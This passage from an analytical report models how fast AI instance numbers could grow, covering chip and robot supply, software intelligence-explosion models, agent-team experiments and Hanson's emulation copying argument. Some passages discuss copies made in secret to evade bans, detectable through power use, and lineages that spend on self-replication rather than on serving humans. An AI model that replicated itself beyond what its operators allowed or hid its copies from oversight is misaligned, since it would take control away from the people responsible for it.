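If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend, because it starts from a tiny base and most current buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

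Precision reducers are the robot parts closest to running short. These gears convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if other industries used none. Hands with many moving fingers could triple the number each robot needs. Suppliers can expand, since the gears require far less precision than computer chips. But a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

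Denain and Rivière also looked at how quickly manufacturers have responded to sudden demand. During the Second World War, annual growth in US fighter-plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million if the supply of reducers grew quickly. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant.

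Even that would be only one new humanoid for every 13 human births. Production could speed up further once robots help build factories and other robots, but Denain and Rivière expect this to matter only after manufacturers have deployed many capable robots.

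## Models of growth during the transition

Projections based on chip sales and prices leave out the ways AI systems might speed up their own growth. If AI can do the work of engineers and researchers, a larger AI population could earn more money to spend on chips, or find ways to run more copies on the same chips. Kremer's theory describes a similar feedback for people, with food in place of chips. Several models estimate how strong this feedback would be for AI.

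### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which a leading AI company automates its own research during 2027. In the scenario's compute supplement, Dean estimates how many AI researchers that company could run.

| Period | Company's computing power (H100 equivalents) | Share that runs AI researchers | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy |
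|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 250,000 | 1% | | |
| 2025 | 1 million | 3% | | |
| 2026 | 4 million | 4% | | |
| Early 2027 | 7 million | 6% | 300,000 | 230 |
| Spring 2027 | 9 million | 6% | 400,000 | 290 |
| Summer 2027 | 12 million | 6% | 500,000 | 360 |
| Late 2027 | 15 million | 6% | 600,000 | 430 |
| End of 2027, headline figure | 15 to 20 million | 6% | about 1 million | about 500 words (50 times human speed) |

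The headline figure implies about twice as much output as the row above it, even if each token counts as a whole word. This may be partly because the quarterly rows are averages, and the company would end the year with more chips than it averaged over the quarter.

Dean describes the split of computing power as a best guess. The share for AI researchers stays at 6% because the company would soon have more of them than it could run experiments for. Experiments therefore take 35% of its computing power by late 2027, up from 6% in 2026, while the share for serving customers falls from 28% to 13%.

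To convert computing power into a number of copies, Dean assumed the company would have 4,000 chips of its own design to run AI researchers in early 2027, each with 200 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. Dean guessed the company would value the number of copies and their speed about equally, which gave an estimate of 300,000 copies at around 20 times human speed.

Those numbers fit the memory formula for speed if each group of four chips shares one set of weights. The model has 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes, and each copy's context takes up 25 gigabytes. A group running 300 copies must read 12.5 terabytes to generate one token for each copy. Its four chips can read a total of 2,880 terabytes per second, so each copy generates 230 tokens per second. A thousand such groups run 300,000 copies.

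At the roughly 1.25 megabytes per token that Dean assumed, the 25 gigabytes hold only 20,000 tokens. The coding sessions that SemiAnalysis replayed in 2026 had a median input of 88,000 tokens, which would slow each copy to about 76 tokens per second. However, Kimi K2.6 needs only 35 kilobytes per token, though it is a smaller model. With storage that compact, long sessions would hardly slow the copies.

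The later rows assume that the company gets more chips and that its AI researchers find ways to shrink the model from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion while making it far more capable. In the scenario, AI help makes AI research 4 times faster in early 2027, 10 times faster in spring, 50 times faster in summer and 2,000 times faster by the end of the year. Dean took these multiples from the scenario's story about AI capabilities, and they don't follow from the number of copies.

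It is too early to check the 2027 figures, but some of the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can be compared with estimates from Epoch AI.

| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World AI computing power, end of 2025 | 18 million H100 equivalents | over 15 million in January 2026 |
| Leading company's computing power, 2025 | 1 million H100 equivalents on average | 1.1 million for OpenAI in the second half of the year |
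| World spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600 billion | approaching $1 trillion a year in May |
| Growth in the leading company's revenue, 2026 | 3.2-fold | about fivefold a year for the leading developers |

Dean's forecast was close on computing power but too low on money. If the world's total computing power grows about 2.7-fold in 2026, as recent chip sales suggest, it will end the year at roughly 40 million H100 equivalents, the figure Dean forecast.

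The forecast depends much more on what the copies can do. In the scenario, AI systems become better than the best human programmers in March 2027. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a review whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. But GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers could solve in hours or days. Anthropic's most-used internal platform had 30,000 agents that August, a tenth of the number Dean expected at one company in early 2027.

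### Buying workers with output

AI 2027 covers one company with a planned supply of chips. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) models a whole economy in which AI can substitute for human workers. Such an economy can turn part of its output into more labour each year, which then produces more output.

Output depends on the number of workers L, human or digital, and on the stock of other capital K, such as buildings and machines:

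output = A × Lᵅ × K^(1 − α)

A is the level of technology, which this version of the model holds constant. The economy saves a share s of its output and spends a fraction f of those savings on AI. If a digital worker costs c dollars to build, the economy adds s × f × output ÷ c of them a year. The rest of the savings goes into K. In the long run L and K grow at the same rate. If little of either wears out, that rate is:

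g = A × s × (f ÷ c)ᵅ × (1 − f)^(1 − α)

Growth is thus proportional to the savings rate and rises as digital workers get cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu set α at 0.7 and used figures for the United States, with 165 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. They found that growth exceeds 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate, if:

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

With a savings rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country, a digital worker must cost no more than $15,000. At 30%, the limit rises to about $27,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost at $15,000, right at the limit for a 20% savings rate. This is the price of enough hardware to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's figure for the brain. If digital workers cost ten times as much, growth would be about 6% a year.

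The cost per worker may now be the easier part of the condition to meet. An instance of GPT-5 uses far less arithmetic than the brain-based figure, so its hardware costs much less than $15,000. But GPT-5 can't do everything an average American worker does, and the growth model assumes that a digital worker can. For manual jobs, c would also have to include the price of a robot.

Growth of 30% a year would double the digital workforce every 2.6 years. The world's AI computing power has been growing much faster than that because companies spend a larger share of their money on it each year. In the model's long run, AI receives a fixed share of all investment, so the digital workforce can grow only as fast as the economy unless digital workers keep getting cheaper.

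Before then, growth could be far faster. If the world saved 20% of its output and spent 70% of that on AI, it would have about $16 trillion a year for digital workers. At $15,000 each, that would buy about a billion in the first year, or one for every eight people. Chip makers couldn't fill an order that large, and their prices would rise sharply if they tried. Erdil and Besiroglu tested a version in which investment takes a few years to produce workers, and found only slightly slower growth. A lasting rise in chip prices would slow growth more because it would raise c.

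They also consider what happens when technology improves. If doubling every input to production doubles output, and doubling research inputs eventually raises productivity by about 25%, then doubling everything gives about 2.5 times the output. Because output more than doubles, the economy can reinvest the extra, and growth keeps speeding up. The 25% comes from estimates for the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, which already account for ideas getting harder to find.

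The objections that Erdil and Besiroglu take seriously include regulation and shortages of things that investment can't quickly supply, such as land and energy. A few essential jobs that AI can't do could also hold back everything else. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and they warn that they had to apply their models to growth rates well beyond those at which economists have tested them.

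### Automating some tasks before others

For years, AI will probably be able to do some tasks and not others. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models that period, and anyone can run it online with their own assumptions.

In GATE, investment pays for chips, chip factories and research that improves chips and algorithms. GATE combines the results into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. The economy divides effective compute between training AI models and running them (inference). More training compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more inference compute supplies more digital workers for the tasks AI can already do. People, digital workers and other capital produce output, some of which pays for further investment.

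Suppose AI can do half of all tasks. Doubling inference compute would double the number of digital workers on that half, but people would still have to do the rest. If the tasks depend on each other, extra digital workers add less and less output, much as in Amdahl's law. At some point the economy gains more by using its chips to train a model that can do more tasks than by running more digital workers. The AI population could therefore grow fast for a while with only modest economic growth, until training enabled AI to do more tasks.

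What happens to workers displaced by AI also matters. GATE allows two extremes, in which these workers either all move smoothly to the remaining tasks, which eases shortages there, or never work again.

In GATE, a single planner sets investment to maximize total consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how AI will develop. Users can add uncertainty or make the planner overlook some of the wider benefits of research, and either change tends to reduce investment. Real investors compete, borrow and often guess wrong, so the model is a better guide to what would be worth building than to what companies will build.

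GATE also ranks all tasks by how much compute it takes to automate them, without distinguishing office work from manual work. It could therefore automate plumbing as soon as there was enough compute, even if nobody had built the robots. It also leaves out shortages of training data and the appearance of new kinds of work. The omission of robots matters most for a count of digital workers, because a lack of robots could keep AI out of a large share of jobs long after the software was good enough.

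### Better algorithms, more researchers

New chips take years of manufacturing and construction, but a company can install a better algorithm on its existing chips almost at once. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines what would happen if AI could do all the research that improves AI software, with a fixed amount of hardware. Better algorithms would let more AI researchers run on the same chips, and those researchers would find more improvements.

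The difficulty is that improvements get harder to find. Forethought measures this with a number r, the returns to research, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The number of researchers has also doubled, so:

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r − 1)

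Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, more time if r is below 1, and the same time if r is exactly 1.

Suppose a company starts with 1,000 AI researchers and the first doubling takes 30 days, so it needs 30,000 researcher-days of work.

| Round | Researchers | Work needed if r = 1.2 | Time | Work needed if r = 0.7 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 30,000 researcher-days | 30 days | 30,000 researcher-days | 30 days |
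| 2 | 2,000 | 53,000 | 27 days | 81,000 | 40 days |
| 3 | 4,000 | 95,000 | 24 days | 217,000 | 54 days |

The company reaches 8,000 researchers after 81 days if r is 1.2 and after 125 days if r is 0.7. With r at 1.2, it would have a million researchers after about six months, and the formula gives an infinite number after nine. With r at 0.7, a million would take about four and a half years. That is still fast, because the number of researchers would grow almost fivefold a year on average without any new chips.

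The formula can't hold forever. Forethought notes that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is some limit to what a fixed amount of hardware can do. Nobody knows how far away that limit is, but it seems to be distant, since people learn with much less computation than developers use to train AI.

### Evidence on the returns to research

To estimate r, analysts compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For computer algorithms in general, Forethought puts the median efficiency gain at 28% a year and growth in the relevant workforce at about 7%, which gives an r of about 4. It advises against putting much weight on that figure. Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

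These estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, as well as abilities that earlier models lacked. Forethought thinks each could raise r by up to a factor of two, so it puts the current value at roughly 1–4. It then lowers the range to 0.5–2 for a world with fixed hardware, because researchers would no longer get more computing power for experiments each year.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last excludes values below 1. Chan and colleagues used the averages to calculate how quickly progress would speed up from the present pace, at which better software doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times faster after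 about 17 months.

That calculation also depends on how much extra researchers speed things up at any given moment. Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality A as:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is research labour, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ measures the gain from adding researchers, and r is λ ÷ β. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ of 1.40 means twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers often duplicate each other's work. If r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take 23 months instead of 17 with a λ of 1, and almost four years with a λ of 0.5.

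The high λ may reflect growth in computing power, which rose alongside the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that some of the progress credited to better software may only have been possible because of bigger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. They also note that the estimates use the number of people publishing in a field as a stand-in for research effort, which could bias r in either direction. And the estimates measure how efficiently models train, while the number of copies depends on how efficiently models run.

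Chan and colleagues observe that, even at their current pace, efficiency gains in running models could multiply an automated research workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

They also estimate how large the workforce could be at the start, using Epoch AI's method for counting OpenAI's digital workers. They divide about 10¹³ tokens a day by the 500,000 tokens that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours in METR's RE-Bench tests, and get 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But the models did slightly worse with those tokens than human experts did in eight hours. At the 800,000 to 8 million tokens implied by GPT-5's results on METR's software tasks, the same chips could run 1.3 to 12.5 million researchers. Even the low figure is based on the company no longer serving customers.

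The need for experiments could still hold the AI researchers back. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody has settled whether they do. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, which suggests that researchers can learn a good deal from small experiments. But small experiments are less useful for finding methods that work only at large scale.

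Training also takes time, often three months or more for the largest models. Forethought answers that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. If training became 30 times as efficient, the company could cut the length of a run to a third and still train with ten times as much effective compute. Training time would then delay the feedback but not stop it, as long as efficiency keeps improving.

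In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers thought abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster, with a lot of uncertainty. They expected the time experiments take to be a major constraint. In AI 2027, the speedup exceeds that range by the summer of 2027.

### Can research be divided among unlimited copies?

All of these software models assume that research always goes faster with more researchers. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He points out that a second factory doubles the output of goods, but a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time and then combine the results.

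The standard models do allow each extra researcher to add less than the last. But they also imply that enough researchers could make any improvement arbitrarily quickly. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory trying to raise its productivity. However many engineers join the project, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to install and test each change before anyone can build on it. With a good simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once. Trammell calls tools of this kind parallelization technology, and includes software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In his model:

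effective research = whichever is smaller, the research labour available or the amount that parallelization technology can put to use

If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research labour grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than research labour grows but faster than the technology being researched, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep it rising.

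In the example with r at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much research as the last. If the company can use all its researchers, their number doubles each round and each round takes about 11% less time than the one before. If the number it can use grows only 1.9-fold, each round takes about 6% less time. At 1.78-fold, every round takes the same time, and below that progress slows down, even though the company could run twice as many copies each round. A shortfall of about a tenth in how fast coordination improves is therefore enough to make growth steady instead of explosive.

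Trammell sees two obstacles in AI research. First, some steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any single run. Second, a million researchers are useful only to the extent that they divide up the promising directions, avoid repeating each other and learn from each other's results.

Trammell allows several replies. AI researchers could improve at judging which ideas are worth trying much faster than people do, which could speed up progress without adding researchers. They wouldn't leave to found rival companies, which makes a large difference in some economic models. Copies of today's models tend to share the same blind spots, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a hundred people would, but developers could train them to be more varied than any human team. New copies need no years of education, and they can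 start with the same knowledge and share their code and results directly. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together. The AI population could later outgrow that higher limit too.

How much this matters depends on how much extra agents add to progress, which hardly anyone has tried to measure. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and the same fixed period to work on it. Fixing the period separates the effect of adding agents from the effect of ideas running out over time. Researchers could see how many agents can work on a problem before they start repeating each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

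### Experiments with teams of agents

Researchers ran several related experiments in 2026, with far fewer agents than Trammell's question concerns. *AIRA_2* (2026) tested one, four or eight agents, each with its own chip, on 30 data-science contests from the website Kaggle. The scores are roughly the percentage of other contest entries that the agents' solutions would have beaten.

| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
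|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 57 | 64 |
| 4, building on each other's solutions | 57 | 71 | 77 |
| 8, building on each other's solutions | 60 | 72 | 76 |
| 8, sharing nothing | 55 | 64 | 65 |

At 24 hours, four agents scored about 14 points higher than one, and eight scored less than one point higher than four. The margin of error on each score is 3 to 4 points, so the test can't distinguish four agents from eight after the first few hours. Some levelling off is expected with this kind of score, because each further point requires beating stronger competitors.

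The eight agents that shared nothing improved quickly at first, then stopped at about the level that a single agent eventually reached. Sharing made the extra chips worthwhile. Eight cooperating agents scored 60 after three hours, slightly more than one agent scored after 24 hours with the same total chip time, so dividing the work lost little or nothing. A better model helped more than extra agents did. Replacing Gemini 3.0 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the eight agents' score after 24 hours from 72 to 82.

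Two experiments come close to Trammell's proposal because they used nanochat, another small language model that agents try to train more efficiently. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents organised themselves into three teams, which worked on the model's design, its training schedule and the method for adjusting its weights. They needed 34 five-minute experiments to reach an accuracy that a single agent reached after 65. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did no better on nanochat than one.

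Differences in communication may explain part of the contrast, but communication didn't always keep agents improving in the second study. Parallel agents beat a single agent on three of its four tasks, by 21% on one of them. On that task, however, they improved by only 1.2% over the second half of their budget, and agents that could talk to each other also levelled off. Agents did better when they periodically discarded the record of their session and started again. A team that did this finished 15% ahead of parallel agents even on a task where the parallel agents kept improving throughout. Long sessions seem to make agents stick to their earlier ideas, and adding more agents that do the same doesn't help much.

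How the agents organise themselves also affects their performance. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) had agents speed up small programs that run on AI chips. Agents that shared their experience and took specialised roles produced programs that ran in 2% to 28% less time than those from agents working independently. They also beat agents that shared experience without specialising, by 1% to 34%. In Trammell's terms, these are improvements in parallelization technology, and they came from changing the software around the agents. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* challenges the rule of thumb that more agents are better, and notes that in long tasks a single error can spread through all the later steps.

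Research on physical systems also needs equipment for each agent. *ENPIRE* (2026) paired every agent with a robot, and the agents copied and merged each other's successful training methods. With more agent-robot pairs, they found a reliable way to control the robots in much less time. To continue the trend, a laboratory would have to buy another robot for each new agent.

These results provide little evidence about hundreds of thousands of copies. Going from eight agents to the 300,000 that the AI 2027 scenario describes for early 2027 would take about 15 more doublings. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, so a company can organise a group of that size around one question. But OpenAI has not reported repeating the attempt with only 1,000 agents, so it is unclear how much longer a smaller group would have needed.

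## AI numbers as a population

Demographers explain population growth through births, deaths and the ages at which they happen. These ideas only partly apply to AI. A person takes about two decades to become a worker, while an operator can start another copy of a trained model in seconds.

| | Person | AI instance |
|---|---|---|
| Time from birth to working age | 15 to 25 years | Seconds or minutes, after months of training for the first copy |
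| Cost of one more | About $234,000 to raise a child to 17 in the United States | Roughly $2 to $10 an hour for a frontier agent, with no extra training |
| Who decides on it | Parents | The operator, a customer, or another agent |
| What ends a life | Disease, injury, old age | The end of the task, a shutdown, withdrawal of the model, worn-out chips |
| Variation between individuals | Different genes and upbringing | The same weights with different inputs |
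| What stops growth | Food and disease in the past, parents' choices now | Chips, power, customers, owners and law |

The cost of raising a child is the US Department of Agriculture's 2017 estimate for a middle-income couple. The hourly cost of an agent comes from OpenAI's spending on the Navier–Stokes problem.

Over the long run, a human population's growth depends on R, the number of daughters per woman who survive to have children themselves, and T, the average age of mothers when they give birth:

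growth rate per year ≈ ln R ÷ T

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) mentions the Hutterites, a religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century, as an extreme case. If all nine children survived and mothers gave birth at 28 on average, the population would grow about 5.4% a year and double in 13 years. Even if the average age were 20, doubling would take nine years.

For AI instances, T could be a minute. If every instance started one copy of itself each minute, a single instance would become a million in 20 minutes, if there were enough chips to run them all. Births determine how large a human population becomes, but the available chips and work determine how many AI copies start, so an AI birth rate is of little use in a forecast.

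Deaths also affect population size less for AIs than for humans. When a company withdraws a model, all its copies stop running, but its successor can run on the same chips, so the population may stay the same size.

Shared weights also change how losses occur. If 1,000 people each have a 2% risk of dying in a year, about 20 die. If 1,000 instances share weights, and there is a 2% chance that a fault in those weights stops them all, the average loss is also 20, but the actual loss is either none or 1,000.

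Demographic concepts apply better to chips than to AI instances, because chips have a date of manufacture and a limited working life. With growth of 2.5 times a year, about 60% of installed computing power is less than a year old, compared with less than 2% of humans. If chip sales stopped and every chip lasted five years, 40% of the computing power would go out of service over the first four years and the other 60% in the fifth.

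### Hanson's copying argument

Hanson's 1994 essay is about uploads, which he later called emulations or "ems". An upload is a hypothetical software copy of a particular human brain. Engineers would make one by scanning the brain's cells and connections and modelling them on a computer. Hanson thought people might manage this before they understood intelligence well enough to design it.

His example is an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more copies of her exist. She would agree to a copy if its wages could pay for a life she considers worth living. The copy could borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. It would need no childhood or law school, so she could keep making copies as long as wages stayed above her minimum.

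Suppose that lawyers earn $100 an hour and that the hardware and power for an emulated lawyer cost $5 an hour. One emulated lawyer wants at least $15 an hour beyond that cost, and another will accept $1. Copies of both enter the market and wages fall. The first stops copying itself when the wage drops below $20, while the second continues until the wage reaches $6. There are then more lawyers than before, most of them copies of the second, and many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs.

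Hanson's argument therefore holds even if only a few emulations like being copied, provided there are enough of them that they can't agree among themselves to keep wages high. He expected growth to stop either at a limit of values, where no capable emulation wants more copies at the going wage, or at subsistence, where a copy can barely pay its running cost. He thought selection would weaken the limit of values, because the emulations most willing to work for little would make up a growing share of the population. In the long run, he expected the lineages with the best return on their investments to win, rather than those that copied themselves most eagerly, since getting the best return sometimes means spending on skills instead of copies.

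The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib, calls Malthus's model a colossal failure for biological humans over recent centuries, but thinks it will finally apply once people can copy minds like software. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he also complains that Hanson tacitly treats emulations as just as human as anyone else.

That complaint barely affects the copying argument. Today's AI instances don't negotiate a minimum wage. Their owner decides whether to run another one and keeps whatever it earns above its running cost, so wages could fall to that cost without any selection for willing workers. Hanson (1998) made a similar point on a mailing list. When a reader asked why he assumed that machine intelligences would be slaves, he replied that he hadn't assumed this and that his results were the same either way.

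### His figures for numbers, speed and growth

Hanson put the argument into a standard growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In the model, machines can do any human job, and investors build more of them whenever it pays. He assumed that computer prices halve every two years, that other technology improves 1% a year and that the human population grows 1.5% a year. World output then grows 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. Without such machines, it would grow 4.3% a year and double every 16 years.

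He didn't give a doubling time for the machines themselves, but one follows from the model. Machine workers together earn a fixed share of output, and the wage of each falls as fast as computer prices. So:

growth in numbers = growth in output + rate at which computer prices fall

Prices that halve every two years fall at a continuous rate of about 35% a year. Adding this to 45% gives a growth rate of 80%, so the machine population multiplies by about 2.2 each year and doubles every ten months. AI computing power is now growing at a similar rate, but that is because companies are spending a rising share of their money on chips. In Hanson's model, the machines' own earnings fund their expansion.

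The model generously assumes that producers can make new capital instantly and that capital never wears out, but its assumption that technology improves at a fixed rate is conservative. If customers insist on humans for services worth 5% of output, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. When Hanson let technology improve with experience instead, a small cut in the importance of human labour reduced the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and a slightly larger cut produced growth that kept accelerating. Because the results are so sensitive to the assumptions, they are better evidence that fast growth is possible than for any particular rate.

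His later figures are much more extreme. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), he argued that an emulation economy might double in a month, a week or even less, because factories could make workers as fast as the machines those workers operate. He also noted that typical communities had grown from bands of 20 to 50 people to villages of about 1,000 and then cities of about a million, each roughly the square of the last. Continuing the pattern would give communities of a trillion emulations, but two steps are very weak evidence for such a projection.

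Monthly doubling requires a continuous growth rate of about 830% a year. The United States produces roughly a third of a dollar of output a year for each dollar of capital. Even an economy that invested everything it produced would need about 25 times as much output per dollar of capital to grow that fast. Unlimited labour would help, since factories could run day and night with as many workers as they could use, but labour alone seems unlikely to raise output per dollar of capital 25-fold.

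Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the scenario in the most detail. According to MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he expected most emulations to be copies of the best few hundred humans and to typically run at 1,000 times human speed. Many would last only a few hours. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes clans of possibly billions or trillions of copies, all made from about 1,000 original brains.

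| Year | Emulations or machine workers | Speed | Output doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | As many as factories can build and lenders will finance | 260 times human in one example | No figure |
| 2001 | About 2.2 times as many each year | Not modelled | 18 months |
| 2015 | Communities of about a trillion | No figure | A month, a week or less |
| 2016 | Clans of possibly billions or trillions | Typically 1,000 times human | A month or a few weeks |

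At 1,000 times human speed, a month of calendar time is about 83 years of experience. An emulation would see the economy double about once in a long career, less often than people do today. Hanson expected the whole era to last perhaps a year or two, which its inhabitants would experience as one or two thousand years.

AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that running a brain emulation twice as fast takes about twice the computing power but the same amount of memory. As long as computing power is the main cost, the same budget buys one emulation at 1,000 times human speed or about 1,000 at human speed. Running emulations very slowly saves little money, because each still needs its full memory.

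Nobody has emulated a human brain, and AI has advanced through trained models instead. Hanson assumed in the book that emulations would arrive while other AI was still less than halfway to human ability, which now looks unlikely. His claims about wages and population size could still apply to trained models, since they require only cheap copies that can do the work. His claims about clans, careers and retirement depend on the copies having human minds.

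### Owners, law and demand

The copying argument only works if someone is free to make another copy whenever it would earn more than it costs. Anyone with enough chips can copy a model whose weights are public, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and their chosen partners can copy those companies' best models.

A single owner would stop adding copies before their price fell to the running cost. If the elasticity of demand is ε and greater than 1, the most profitable price is:

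price = running cost × ε ÷ (ε − 1)

With an elasticity of demand of 2, the owner charges twice the running cost and runs a quarter as many copies as there would be in a competitive market. Hanson allowed that a family of copied emulations might similarly decide its numbers jointly, so that it could charge enough to recover the cost of training. Rival models weaken this restraint because each owner has to match the others' prices.

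Theft would weaken it further. Hanson worried that an emulation who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies working as slaves. But someone who stole an AI's weights would need a large data centre to run millions of copies.

Governments could ban copying, license it or tax it. Hanson thought a ban in one country would mostly delay copying until another country allowed it, and that people might also make copies in secret. How easily they could hide the copies depends on how much power the model needs. A million agents need about 16 megawatts at the rate AgentPerf measured for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and an ordinary industrial site could use that much without attracting much notice. A million frontier agents, at one to five per chip, would need roughly 200 to 900 megawatts, which a grid operator would almost certainly notice.

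Hanson preferred a tax whose revenue would compensate the people who lost work. He pointed out that if everyone counted each copy as a person, the tax would take from the poor to benefit the relatively rich. If a tax doubled the cost of running a copy and sellers passed it on in full, the number of copies would fall by three quarters if the elasticity of demand were 2, but by only about 30% if it were 0.5.

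He also objects to strict control on moral grounds, writing in *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* that forcing digital minds to stay servile to humans looks a lot like slavery. He also describes people who see little value in minds living at subsistence and want strong limits on all reproduction. Whether the charge of slavery applies depends on what sort of minds the copies have. If they have no interests of their own, limiting their number would be a business restriction, like a cap on the number of taxis.

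Limited demand is the most important qualification to the copying argument. Shiller expects it to matter more than computing power because the chip industry has met demand over the past half-century. The 2026 chip shortage is an exception so far, but the copying argument is about what happens after factories have had time to expand.

Hanson's reasoning determines the price at which copying stops, but the number of copies at that price depends on the elasticity of demand for their work. Suppose a million copies find work at $10 an hour and each costs $1 an hour to run. As the price falls to $1, the number of copies rises to 3.2 million if the elasticity is 0.5 and to 100 million if it is 2. In both cases each copy earns only its running cost. Cheaper chips would then lower the running cost and let both populations grow again.

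### Claims on shared resources

Copies could also compete with people for resources that a society divides per person. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers digital minds whose claims to resources and influence might be stronger than any human's. Their claims could become this strong partly because people can create digital minds far faster than they can have children, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans.

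Suppose a world government paid everyone $1,000 a year from a fixed annual budget of $8.3 trillion. If 8.3 billion digital minds gained the same right, each payment would fall to $500. If the number of digital minds then grew 2.5-fold a year, the payment would fall to about $290 after one year and $140 after two.

The payment would also give people a reason to make copies that no customer wanted. If a copy cost $100 a year to run and received $140, its owner or the copy itself could profit without the copy doing any work. Copying would continue until the payment fell to $100, which would happen at a total population of 83 billion. Limited demand for labour would not stop it. Giving each copy a vote would raise the same problem, and Hanson noted in 1994 that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification.

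A society could avoid this by giving no payments to new copies, by sharing one entitlement among all copies of a mind, or by requiring anyone who makes a copy to provide for it. Each rule requires people to agree on which copies count as separate individuals, and they haven't yet.

A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom define "super-beneficiaries" as individuals who get more well-being from resources than any human could, but then give large numbers as one reason to expect them. Having many copies doesn't make any one of them better at turning resources into well-being. The objection is fair, but the fund still runs short because of the total number of recipients.

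None of this applies to AI instances now, because they have no right to payments or votes. They compete with people only through their owners, who buy electricity and land. Fast growth might also leave people better off. In Hanson's 2001 model, income per machine falls while total output rises sharply, and humans who keep a constant share of the capital become much richer.

### A model of two linked populations

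In a November 2026 paper, Lo and Zhao model humans and AI as two populations that affect each other's growth. They count a fixed amount of computing as one AI instance, so a large model counts as several. Instances with the same weights or training method form a lineage, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment. With cycles of three months to a year, 25 to 120 AI generations pass in one human generation.

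In a normal cycle, each instance earns enough to pay for m instances in the next. Some instances spend a fraction c of their earnings on a service that benefits humans, while the other instances spend everything on replication. Lo and Zhao call spending on the service aligned behaviour. Each cycle also has a probability p of a failure that hits the whole lineage at once, such as a fault in its weights or a loss of power. Instances then survive only to the extent that humans restore them or the lineage can recover by itself.

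If humans prefer to restore the instances that helped them, helping works like insurance. A lineage that helps nobody grows fastest until the first failure and may then lose everything. Let s be the probability that humans correctly judge whether an instance has helped, and let a be the lineage's own capacity to recover, divided by the humans' capacity to restore it. If humans give no rewards in normal cycles, the share of helpful activity that makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run is:

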